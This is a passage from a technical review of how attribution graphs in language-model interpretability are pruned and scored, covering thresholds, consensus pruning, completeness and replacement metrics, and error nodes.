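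The result here is close to the standard method's, but the two can differ widely. The standard edge score accounts for how much the target node matters to the output. Liu and colleagues' rule applies the same threshold to every node, so a feature with almost no influence on the logit keeps its main inputs, just as an important one does. Such a feature disappears only if the rule removes its edges to all later nodes. In a large graph, this could leave long branches that barely affect the output.

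The ranking can also place a node higher because of paths that the cut then removes. R and F2 each have a direct edge of 0.20 to L, and R ranks higher only because it also reaches L through F2, which the cut removes.

It is somewhat unclear which rule the experiments used. An edge that reaches the threshold is kept according to the text but removed according to the pseudocode. Because the scores are normalised to add up to 1, the pseudocode's rule would delete the weakest input of every node, including the only input of any node that has just one. The settings also list separate thresholds for nodes and edges (0.8 and 0.98 for two of the models, 0.9 and 0.99 for a third), although the text describes only one threshold. The code may therefore be closer to the standard two cuts than the description suggests. This matters less for the study than it would for a diagram, because Liu and colleagues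 use the graph to choose which features to edit and then test the edits directly.

### Merging positions first

*DifFRACT* keeps the standard order but changes the graph before the first cut. Its image model works with 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, and the same feature is often active at many of them. The method merges all of a feature's nodes into one and adds up their edge weights. It also merges the input nodes within each of the model's two streams, one for the image and one for the text. The median sizes at each stage, for graphs that explain an image feature and graphs that explain a text feature, are:

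| Stage | Nodes, image | Nodes, text | Edges, image | Edges, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| Merged | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| Pruned | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

For image features, merging removes far more nodes than pruning. This helps explain why pruning reduces the nodes in these graphs by a factor of only about 2.4 and the edges by about 10, far less than in language models. The graphs for text features start smaller but are larger after pruning, because their influence is spread more evenly and it takes more nodes to reach 80% of it.

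Merging can also change which nodes are kept. In the example, E1 and E2 would become a single input node with an influence of 0.64. *DifFRACT* exempts error nodes from pruning and leaves them out of the ranking, so the total influence without R is 2.04. The input node, F3 and F1 together account for 84% of that total, which is above the 80% threshold, so F2 is pruned. Without merging, F2 would be needed to reach 80% and would be kept.

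Adding up the weights can also cancel out real contributions. If a feature contributes +2 to a target at one position and −2 at another, the merged edge has a weight of zero and the edge cut will remove it. The method therefore merges only after building the graph, so that such features are still found, and it stores a map of where each feature is active. Merging positions is a reasonable tradeoff for images, where the question is usually which features take part, but it would suit language models less well. In the acronym graph, for instance, the explanation depends on which word each feature is active on.

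The other change is that the image and text streams are pruned separately, each with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98. Text features are concentrated in the early layers and image features dominate the deep ones, so a single ranking could delete one stream entirely from some layers, even where it takes part in the computation. Separate rankings prevent this, but a weak feature in one stream can then survive while a stronger one in the other is removed.

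To measure the error that pruning adds, *DifFRACT* compares the sum of the edges into the target feature with the feature's actual preactivation, leaving out constant terms. Before pruning, the mean relative error was 7.9% for image features and 5.1% for text features, mostly because the method ignores very small contributions from the start. Pruning raised these errors to 12.4% and 9.1%.

That is a small loss for a large reduction in size, but the measure can understate the loss. It adds up signed contributions, so deleting an edge of +3 and another of −3 leaves the error unchanged, and on some targets pruning lowered the error. It also counts only the edges that enter the target directly. In the worked example, after the node cut removes F2, deleting both edges into F1 would disconnect the prompt from the output without changing the error.

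## Choosing the thresholds, and how far the result depends on them

The size of a pruned graph depends heavily on the node threshold. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four thresholds, and for each they report the number of nodes left and the completeness score. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that does not come from error nodes. In this comparison, deleted nodes count as errors too. The last two columns follow from their figures:

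| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness | Nodes removed since the row above | Completeness lost per removed node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | | |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 99 | 0.0004 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 82 | 0.0016 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 28 | 0.0043 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the share of influence that the cut discards, but increases the graph from 55 nodes to 137.

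Removing a node lowers completeness, on average, about four times as much between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.80 as between 0.95 and 0.90, and more than ten times as much between 0.80 and 0.70. Some increase is inevitable, because the least influential nodes go first. At a natural stopping point, the loss per node would jump suddenly after a long run of removals that barely lowered completeness. Four points are too few to rule out such a jump, but they give no sign of one. Halving the graph lowers completeness by about 0.05 in the first step, 0.10 in the second and 0.12 in the third. If the curve bends anywhere, it bends closer to 0.90 than to the default.

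Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and say they made it by hand, to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret. They also suggest using completeness and a related score to decide how far to prune, but they don't derive their default thresholds from a target value of either.

### What later studies use

Most later studies have kept the node threshold of 0.8, usually without giving their own reason. Hanna and Ameisen took both defaults from the original paper to make their graphs easier to view. *DifFRACT* uses them too, and explains why it prunes its two streams separately but not why it prunes to 80%. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, also sets the node threshold to 0.8. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a circuit study of how AI agents handle memory,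 uses the same node threshold but a looser limit on discarded edges. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) cut the nodes twice, then group features by their responses to a set of related prompts.

| Study | Limit on features | Node threshold | Edge threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | 7,500 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | 4,096 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
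| Birardi and Paulo | 5,000 | 0.8, then 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Patel and colleagues | 7,500 | 0.7 or 0.4 | 0.98 |

Pruning at an edge threshold of 0.85 discards 15% of the total edge score, more than seven times the 2% discarded at 0.98.

Pruning harder saved Patel and colleagues money, because they paid for a language model to group the features. Grouping cost about 60 cents per graph at a node threshold of 0.7 and about 5 cents at 0.4, which left 40 to 80 nodes. They used the 0.4 threshold on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas before naming the state's capital. Of the 100 pruned graphs, 99 contained a feature for that step. Even a very low threshold can therefore be enough for a narrow question, at least when the researcher already knows which feature to look for.

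The same threshold can also give graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues has 27 nodes, while the graphs of Patel and colleagues have around 585 features. The two studies used different models, prompts and types of transcoder, so the gap has several possible causes. But even with the same prompt about Dallas and the same model, Gemma-2-2B, Patel and colleagues worked with 42 features and Birardi and Paulo with 1,182.

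A larger selection does not always add much. Birardi and Paulo's method grouped 458 of those 1,182 features, which gave a completeness of 0.83. A person who annotated a graph of the same prompt selected only 21 features and reached 0.70. When Birardi and Paulo used the groups to redirect the model's answer from one state capital to another, the larger selection succeeded in 40 of 49 cases and the smaller one in 38.

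Researchers working with other kinds of circuit have chosen thresholds more systematically. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection inside the model if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. The study tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001 and compared the resulting circuits on their size, how closely their output matched the full model's, how well they did the task, and how well the model did the task without them. A human reviewer then picked one threshold per model from the best candidates. The final choice still involves judgement, but readers can see what the reviewer gave up by choosing one threshold over another.

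One can also check whether a finding holds at several thresholds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* did this for "neuron features", transcoder features whose weights closely match those of a single neuron in the original model. In the last third of the layers of Gemma 3 4B, they made up between 56% and 61% of the graph's nodes whether the graph kept 10 features per token or 100, so this finding doesn't depend much on the threshold. In early layers their share was much lower and fell further as pruning removed more features, so any exact figure for those layers has to be reported with its threshold.

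### Keeping the edges that survive every cut

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, turns this kind of check into a pruning method. It computes one attribution graph, prunes it with $B$ different pairs of node and edge thresholds, and calls each result a view. Each edge $e$ then receives a stability score, the fraction of views that contain it:

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of views containing } e}{B}$$

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh treats edges with scores from 0.5 up to 1 as possible alternative pathways and those below 0.5 as noise. The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method that analyses many random subsamples of the data and keeps the variables that most of the analyses select. CIRCUS varies the thresholds instead of the data, so that method's guarantee about the rate of false findings does not apply, as Parekh points out. CIRCUS adds 0.19 seconds,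 or 5.5%, to the time needed to compute the graph.

The threshold pairs must produce views that are not nested, meaning that no view contains all the edges of another. If the views are nested, the edges common to all of them are the edges of the smallest view, and the other views add no information.

The seven-node graph from the earlier sections shows the difference. With a node threshold of 0.8 and an edge threshold of 0.75, the cuts keep three edges (F3→L, F1→F3 and E1→F1). With 0.9 and 0.98, they keep all nine. The consensus of these two views is the three-edge view. Crossing the thresholds gives a different result:

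| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | F3→L, F1→F3, E1→F1, R→L, E2→F1 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | F3→L, F1→F3, E1→F1, R→L, F2→L |

Each view now has one edge that the other lacks, and the consensus consists of the four edges they share. However, the single pair of thresholds 0.8 and 0.90 gives the same four edges. Crossing the thresholds ensures that the consensus differs from the views that went into it, but an analyst might still have found it with one view.

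Parekh tested the method on 50 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. With three nested threshold pairs (0.6 and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.98, 0.9 and 0.99), the consensus was identical to one of the views on every prompt. With nine crossed pairs, such as 0.6 with 0.99 and 0.9 with 0.95, the consensus was identical to one of the views on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

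The views from the crossed pairs differed a lot. Parekh measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two views share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two views with 1,000 edges each would have an index of 0.33 if they shared 500. But a view with 1,000 edges would have the same index if all of them were also in a view with 3,000, so some of the difference may be in the views' sizes rather than in which edges rank highest.

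Parekh reports that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, the set of all edges that appear in any view. To check whether the consensus nodes matter in the model, Parekh ran a patching test on 20 prompts, copying the nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output moved towards that answer. The consensus nodes scored 19.4, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Copying all the nodes in the union scored 34.2, so the consensus achieved 57% of the largest effect available.

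### Consensus compared with a single cut

These results are less informative about consensus than they look, because the two most impressive ones seem to come from nested pairs. The 40-fold figure matches Parekh's breakdown for three nested pairs, in which 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, survived every cut. A summary for three pairs also lists a gap of 17.8 between consensus and influence-matched nodes, the same as in the patching test. If both results come from that run, the "consensus" was just the subgraph left by the strictest of three ordinary cuts.

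Read that way, the breakdown is still useful as a second threshold sweep, for edges. It implies about 25,000 edges at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, about 6,800 at the defaults, and 625 at 0.6 and 0.95. The defaults remove nearly three quarters of the edges in the loosest graph.

The patching test is also limited because it copies the activations of nodes, while CIRCUS scores edges. It therefore provides evidence that the nodes carry information about the answer, but not that the edges between them are right. The influence-matched nodes also did worse than random ones, when they should have done better if influence is a good guide to importance. Either the matching was poor or influence was a weak guide on these prompts.

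Parekh's main measure of quality, "influence retained", is the sum of the absolute raw edge weights in a subgraph divided by the same sum for the full graph. This differs from the influence score that pruning uses. In the seven-node graph, multiplying F2's encoder by 100 and dividing its decoder by 100 would leave the transcoder's output and every influence score unchanged. But the two edges into F2 would then have raw weights of 200 each and together make up 95% of the graph's total weight. A subgraph of just those two edges would score 95% on Parekh's measure, even though it isn't connected to the output.

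By this measure, the consensus from nine crossed pairs retained 0.81 on Gemma and 0.89 on Llama. It retained more than an equal number of edges from the union, ranked by influence, on 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of the 20 Llama prompts. For a given number of edges, those with the largest raw weights retain the most by definition, so the consensus could only do better because the union's edges were ranked by something else, presumably the standard edge score. The tightest single cut, which is equivalent to the nested consensus, retained 0.82 on Gemma and 0.89 on Llama, so crossing the thresholds made almost no difference on average.

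The comparison with random edges is harder to explain. The consensus failed to beat random sets of the same size on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts. But the views overlap by only a third on average, so the consensus can make up at most about a third of the union on average. A random set of that size should retain at most about a third of the weight and almost never come close to 0.81. Either the sizes varied enormously between prompts or the code computes something other than the published formula. It seems unwise to rely on these comparisons until someone has checked.

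Parekh also reports that the consensus came about 400 times closer than the influence-ranked set to matching how the full graph divides influence among the candidate tokens. This calculation uses only the graph, without running the model. A few extreme prompts account for much of the gap, since the influence-ranked set's divergence averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 1.74.

Parekh also picked, in hindsight, the best single threshold pair for each prompt, and it beat the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama ones. The consensus still came within 2% of the best pair on every prompt, so using it lost little. This is a stronger defence of the consensus than Parekh's, which is that an analyst would not know the best pair in advance. If "best" means the most influence retained, as the rest of that comparison suggests, an analyst could find the best pair by computing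 retained influence from the graph for every pair.

It is also unclear what stability adds to a ranking by influence. In a separate analysis with 25 threshold pairs, edges that survived every cut had about 70 times the mean influence of those that survived only one. This is expected, because every cut keeps the highest-scoring edges. Parekh compared stability with an approximate measure of the effect of ablating each edge and found a rank correlation of only 0.29. However, with three nested threshold pairs, stability can take only three values, which limits how high the correlation can go.

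An edge that survives every threshold may still disappear if the prompt or the transcoder changes, because all the views come from one graph. Rewording the prompt could activate different features, and retraining the transcoder could produce different ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. Features with a close match in another training run accounted for only about 30% of all feature activations in the smallest transcoder and 14% in the largest. An edge between two features without such a match could have a perfect stability score and still be missing from a graph built with a retrained transcoder.

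Parekh used short factual prompts about capitals, arithmetic and trivia, and models with only one to two billion parameters. Parekh acknowledges that it is unknown whether longer reasoning produces a similar core of stable edges. For now, CIRCUS is most useful as a quick way to check whether an explanation depends on the thresholds. If an edge central to the explanation disappears at slightly different thresholds, the write-up should include that fact.

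### A share of influence or a fixed number of features

Instead of keeping a set share of the influence, a researcher can keep a set number of features. *ADAG* (2026), a system that traces and describes circuits made of neurons, uses another rule and keeps every neuron whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the output it explains. The three rules can give very different results. Suppose that on prompt A six nodes have 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the total influence, and that on prompt B 20 nodes have 5% each:

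| Rule | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 80% of the influence | 3 nodes | 16 nodes |
| Keep 5 nodes | 95% of the influence | 25% of the influence |
| Keep nodes with at least 6% | 4 nodes, 90% of the influence | No nodes |

With a cumulative threshold, the two graphs cover comparable shares of total influence, though not necessarily of the logit, and their sizes can vary. This makes it the better choice for comparing graph sizes. CodeCircuit, for example, gives a classifier the number of features and error nodes left after pruning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses similar counts, along with the density of the graph, to detect faulty reasoning steps. Its hypothesis is that a sparse and fragmented graph may be a sign of an error. If the number of features were fixed, the feature count would be the same for every graph and therefore useless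 to a classifier. Longer prompts have more active features, however, so a classifier that uses these counts could partly be learning the length of the text.

Keeping a fixed number of features makes graphs comparable in how long they take to read and how much work they take to annotate. Chen and colleagues chose budgets of 50 to 800 features per prompt for this reason. They concentrated on budgets up to 200, partly because most ranking methods include the important features in larger sets anyway. In their tests, however, the same number of features reproduced the model's output much better on some prompts than on others. A budget per prompt also doesn't determine the total amount of work, because features differ between prompts. With 50 features each, 100 prompts could require anything from 50 to 5,000 descriptions, depending on how many features they share.

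A budget per prompt also becomes stricter as prompts get longer. A budget of 100 features allows five per token on a 20-token prompt but only one for every two tokens on a 200-token prompt. A budget per token, as in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, avoids this and suits questions about proportions, such as what share of a graph's nodes are neuron features. But it lets the graph grow with the prompt's length. At ten features per token, the graph for a 200-token prompt has 2,000 features.

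When comparing prompts, it therefore seems best to fix whichever quantity the question requires and report the other. A study that cuts every graph at 80% would report each graph's node count, and one that cuts every graph to 100 features would report each graph's completeness. Many studies in effect apply both rules, because on long prompts they limit the number of features before applying the threshold. Two graphs with identical settings may then differ in coverage just because one prompt was longer.

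## Error nodes, discarded influence and the completeness of a pruned graph

A pruned graph can miss part of a computation either because the transcoder failed to reconstruct it, which leaves it in an error node, or because pruning deleted the features that carried it. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, replacement and completeness, to measure how much of a graph is accounted for by features and token embeddings. On a pruned graph, both scores depend on how the calculation treats the deleted nodes.

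### The two scores

The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that run from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* writes it as

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B[L,e]$$

where $E$ is the set of token embeddings and $B[L,e]$ is the influence of embedding $e$ on the logit $L$ over all paths. Together, the embeddings and error nodes have an influence of 1. In the seven-node graph, the embeddings E1 (0.36) and E2 (0.28) give a replacement score of 0.64, and the other 0.36 belongs to the error node R.

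Completeness looks at each node's inputs separately. For every node $v$ with inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that does not come from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the logit:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B[L,v]\, f_v}{\sum_v B[L,v]}$$

The logit itself counts with a weight of 1. In the example:

| Node | Influence | Share of input not from error | Product |
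|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| F2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sum | 2.40 | | 2.04 |

Completeness is therefore 2.04 / 2.40 = 0.85.

A node that gets 90% of its input from features and embeddings adds 90% of its weight to completeness, even if those features get much of their own input from error nodes. Replacement counts only paths that reach all the way back to the prompt. If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is, but replacement is 0.81 with two nodes, 0.59 with five and 0.35 with ten.

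The formulas also imply an exact link between the scores. The error nodes' combined influence is 1 minus replacement, and the denominator of completeness equals the average path length $\ell$, weighted by strength (2.40 in the example). It follows that

$$\text{Completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{Replacement}}{\ell}$$

Completeness is thus the share of the total influence score belonging to non-error nodes. It can rise just because paths get longer. If F3 were a chain of three near-identical features, $\ell$ would be 3.60 and completeness would be 0.90, but replacement would still be 0.64.

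The completeness score can also depend on how the code treats embeddings and error nodes. These nodes have no inputs, so none of their input comes from error. A program that includes them in the average as fully explained would report a completeness of 0.89 for the example.

### Scores for full graphs

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With 10 million features, the CLT graph scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, and the PLT graph scored 0.37 and 0.78. In the PLT graph, 63% of the influence reaching the output starts at error nodes, but its longer paths keep its completeness score close to the CLT graph's.

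These scores appear next to links to graphs pruned at the default settings, but they probably describe the full graphs, because default pruning usually lowers completeness by about 20%, and a pruned graph with a score of 0.80 would have needed a nearly perfect one beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over the unpruned graphs for 260 evaluation prompts. Replacing PLTs with a CLT improved the scores most, and adding features brought large but diminishing returns.

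In 2026, researchers published scores for several open models. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four ways of choosing which CLT features are active, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. One of the four, Per-Layer TopK, is named for activating the same number of features in each layer, but it is also a CLT. *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, reports approximate scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

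| CLT | Model | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | Qwen3-8B-Base | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The Qwen scores are averages over the same 100 prompts. Even with the best of the four CLTs, error nodes accounted for 38% of the influence reaching the output. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes that high score to the version's larger number of active features, so a fair comparison has to keep this number roughly constant across CLTs.

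The higher scores in *CLT-Forge* come from smaller models, and the prompts may have been easier, so they do not show that its CLTs are better. For example, *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of 0.77 for a GPT-2 graph of the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', whereas *Cross-Layer TopK* excluded prompts whose next token was trivial to predict.

Prompt length may also affect the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from features that each describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. On unpruned graphs from 300 conversations, both scores increased with the number of turns. The paper suggests two explanations and leaves both to future work. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or embeddings may account for a smaller share of the total influence. A smaller embedding share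 could raise completeness if paths get longer, but it does not explain a higher replacement score, because that score is the embeddings' influence on the output.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a graph made from all of a model's MLP neurons gets a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because the neurons reproduce the MLP output exactly and leave no error. Many of those neurons are hard to interpret, but the score measures only how much the nodes cover, so a reader still has to check whether they mean anything. Comparing scores at equal sparsity is more useful. With 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored higher than the same number of neurons on 30 prompts, but TopK transcoders did not.

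### Two ways to account for deleted nodes

Suppose the node cut removes F2 from the seven-node graph. F2 supplied 20% of the logit's input and 20% of F3's, so the calculation needs a rule for handling those shares.

One option is to count the discarded inputs as error. The logit then gets 60% of its input from F3 and 40% from error, and F3 gets 80% from F1 and 20% from error. The only remaining path from the prompt to the output goes through F1 and F3, so the replacement score is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The completeness score falls to 0.75.

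The other option is to rescale the remaining inputs so that they add up to 1 again, as the pruning algorithm does before it ranks the edges. This raises replacement to 0.75 and completeness to 0.90, so the pruned graph looks better explained than the full one even though it has lost a feature and four edges.

| Graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| F2 deleted, its share charged to error | 0.48 | 0.75 |
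| F2 deleted, remaining inputs rescaled | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| R deleted, its share charged to error | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| R deleted, remaining inputs rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is the most worrying because deleting the error node and rescaling gives a perfect score, even though the transcoder's reconstruction error is unchanged.

When the calculation counts deleted influence as error, pruning can never raise either score, because each deletion can only break paths from the prompt and shorten the average path. With rescaling, the scores can rise or fall. Deleting F2 raises both because half of F2's input came from R, whereas deleting F1 instead would lower the replacement score to 0.40. A rescaled score is therefore a poor measure of how much the graph loses when a node is deleted.

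Influence lost through edge pruning also needs to be counted as error, because a score that accounts only for pruned nodes would miss it. At an edge threshold of 0.90, pruning also removes the edge from E2 to F1, which supplied a quarter of F1's input. Counting that quarter as error lowers the replacement score from 0.48 to 0.36 and the completeness score from 0.75 to 0.69.

Charging also separates the two kinds of loss. After the node cut, 0.48 of the logit's influence comes from the prompt, 0.20 from R and 0.32 from the deleted feature, F2. The 0.32 is an upper limit on what a looser threshold could trace back to the prompt. Restoring F2 would recover only 0.16, because half of its input comes from R.

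### Which convention the tools use

Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as error when they use the scores to decide how far to prune. The completeness of 0.70 for their acronym graph at the default threshold therefore accounts for the influence lost by pruning nodes. Readers can still easily overestimate what that score means, because it would correspond to a replacement score of only 0.40 if the average path in the graph had two edges.

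The rescaling in the pruning code is reasonable for ranking edges, but it is easy to apply by accident when scoring the pruned graph. A scoring function normally starts by dividing each node's inputs by their sum, so it produces rescaled scores if it is given a graph that has already lost some nodes.

Hanna and colleagues describe the replacement score as a metric on the table of edge weights. *circuit-tracer* builds this table first and prunes the graph later, when it creates the files for the viewer. A score computed from the table describes the unpruned graph, so neither convention applies, and a node threshold of 0.8 gives the same score as one of 0.4.

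"Before pruning" does not always mean the complete graph, though, because the library limits graphs to 7,500 features by default. Ameisen and colleagues count the features beyond such a limit as errors, which lowers the scores. A program that left those features out of the table and normalised the rest would in effect rescale, and could report a higher score for the same prompt.

Neuronpedia's convention for scoring hidden nodes is harder to establish. Its graph format stores an influence value for each node and has an optional default threshold for what it calls dynamic pruning. This threshold controls which nodes the viewer shows, but it does not determine how a score should treat the hidden ones. The convention matters because researchers use the platform's scores as evidence. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), an earlier paper on Birardi and Paulo's method,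 lists Neuronpedia's replacement and completeness scores among its main measures. Comparing a large selection of features with a small one is fair only if both scores count the missing features as error.

A user can check which convention a tool uses by running it on a graph with known scores. For the seven-node graph without F2, scores of 0.48 and 0.75 mean the tool counts deleted influence as error, and scores of 0.75 and 0.90 mean it rescales. If the tool returns 0.64 and 0.85, it is scoring the graph before pruning.

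### Why error nodes survive the cut

The node cut ranks nodes by influence, regardless of whether anyone can interpret them. An error node with a large effect on the output therefore outranks a clearly labelled feature with a small one. This is why the published pseudocode keeps R and drops F2 in the seven-node graph.

Error nodes are also fairly concentrated. At each layer and position, the transcoder divides the part of the MLP's output that it can reconstruct among several features, but everything it misses goes into a single error node. The 18-layer model averages about five active features per error node. A strong concept may therefore be split into several features, each weak enough for pruning to remove, while the unexplained remainder stays in one node.

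The results for Qwen3-8B-Base give a rough idea of how much influence error nodes have. With the Cross-Layer TopK version, each token has 360 active features, 36 error nodes (one per layer) and one embedding. Error nodes make up 9% of the graph, and a completeness of 0.902 means that they account for about 10% of the total influence, so an error node is on average about as influential as any other node. Default pruning removes most features and probably most error nodes, but it has no particular tendency to remove error nodes first.

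The size of the errors varies between layers. When the CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base had the same number of active features in every layer, it failed to explain 5% to 12% of the variance in the first few layers but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Allowing the CLT to move features between layers lowered the figure in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. This is unfortunate for a reader because features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and often represent the intermediate steps that the graph is supposed to reveal. However, a large error in one of these layers does not necessarily produce an important error node, because unexplained variance does not measure influence on the output.

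*DifFRACT* exempts error nodes from pruning, so pruning cannot hide the transcoder's reconstruction error. Keeping every error node would be awkward in a language model with one per layer and position, since a 20-token prompt in Qwen3-8B-Base would have 720 of them. It is practical in *DifFRACT* because the method first merges error nodes across positions. Most of the reduction in graph size from this step comes from merging error and input nodes, not features.

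### Where an error node stops the reader

To explain an output, a reader usually starts at the logit and follows strong edges backwards. The reader can look at what each feature responds to and continue to its inputs, but an error node has no incoming edges and nothing to interpret. In the original model, the part of the MLP output that an error node stands for also depends on earlier computation, and ultimately on the prompt. The graph does not show that dependence because it treats the error as fixed.

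Ameisen and colleagues found a case where error nodes made a graph nearly useless for the main question. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, obscuring the wording with scrambled letters and irregular capitals. The model refused. The graph contained refusal-related features on the first tokens of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words of the request were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what in the request had activated those features.

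They suspect that the prompt was too unlike the text such prompts usually draw on for the CLT to predict the model's activity well. If so, changing the thresholds would not help, because looser thresholds can restore features that pruning deleted but not features that the CLT never provided.

Completeness can be misleading in such a case. In a hypothetical graph, three refusal features form a chain, and the third supplies all of the logit's input. The first feature gets 10% of its input from embeddings and 90% from error nodes, while the second and third each get all of their input from the feature before. Completeness is 0.78, because three of the four nodes with inputs (the logit and the last two features) get nothing from error nodes. Replacement is 0.10, which is a much better indication of how little the graph shows about the cause of the refusal. A gap this large between the two scores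 is a reason to check whether the early part of the explanation is missing.

A graph with a low replacement score can still be useful for some purposes. Ameisen and colleagues identified mechanisms in their other examples despite the error nodes, and later tested them by intervening in the model. Errors on the request matter less for explaining how the refusal features affect the output than for explaining what triggered those features. It therefore helps to check $f_v$, the share of input that does not come from error, for each feature in the proposed explanation, because a score for the whole graph can't show which paths are incomplete.

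Ameisen and colleagues suggest several remedies, including larger replacement models and further training on the kind of text under study. They also propose computing incoming edges for error nodes. The nodes would still be impossible to interpret, but a reader could see which earlier features or words fed into them. In the refusal example, that might be enough to link the refusal to a particular part of the request.

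### What happens when a display hides the errors

Hiding error nodes makes a graph easier to read, and finished diagrams usually show only labelled groups of features. Hiding them does not change any node's influence, but the way the remaining edges are displayed can mislead readers.

In the seven-node graph, F2 gets half its input from E2 and half from R. If a viewer hides R but keeps the original shares, F2 has one visible input of 50%, and a careful reader will notice that something is missing. If the viewer rescales the remaining share, E2 appears to supply 100% of F2's input, and nothing on the screen shows that an input was hidden.

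Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows error nodes, but its edge weights seem to be rescaled in the same way. One feature for discussions of basketball has 45 listed inputs, whose absolute weights add up to 1.00 after rounding. The full graph would contain several hundred features on a prompt of this length, so the weights apparently show each input's share of the input left after pruning. A listed weight of 0.20 could then represent a considerably smaller share of the feature's original input.

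Ten of the 45 inputs are error nodes, which together account for 14% of the listed weight. The largest, at the word "of" in layer 12, has a weight of −0.039 and ties for sixth among all the inputs. A display without error nodes would omit one of the strongest inputs suppressing this feature.

Hand-made diagrams leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score theirs, because they often omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one representing that a prompt is a maths problem. Omitting these features is sensible in an illustration, but it means that the underlying graph's scores should not be presented as scores for the diagram.

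### What to report with a pruned graph

A reader needs both scores before and after pruning, along with the convention for handling deleted nodes and edges. The scores before pruning show how much the transcoder explains, and the drop shows how much pruning removed. If the replacement score is low before pruning, a better transcoder is needed, but if it becomes low only afterwards, a looser threshold may be enough.

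A suitable caption for the seven-node graph would be "Replacement 0.64 and completeness 0.85 before pruning; 0.48 and 0.75 after the node cut, with deleted nodes counted as error." If the program stopped at a maximum number of features, the caption should also give that limit and explain how features beyond it were counted in the scores. It should also mention any hidden error nodes or rescaled edge weights in the display.

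## Mechanisms that an influence cut can remove

Completeness and replacement scores measure how much influence a pruned graph has lost, but not what the lost part did in the model. Losing 20% of the influence may be harmless if it came from hundreds of unrelated features, but serious if it included a step that the explanation needs. Influence scores are calculated for each node separately, ignore signs, and refer to one particular output, and each of these choices can give something important a low score. Other parts of the computation are missing even from the full graph, so changing the pruning threshold can't recover them.

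### Inputs and effects that cancel

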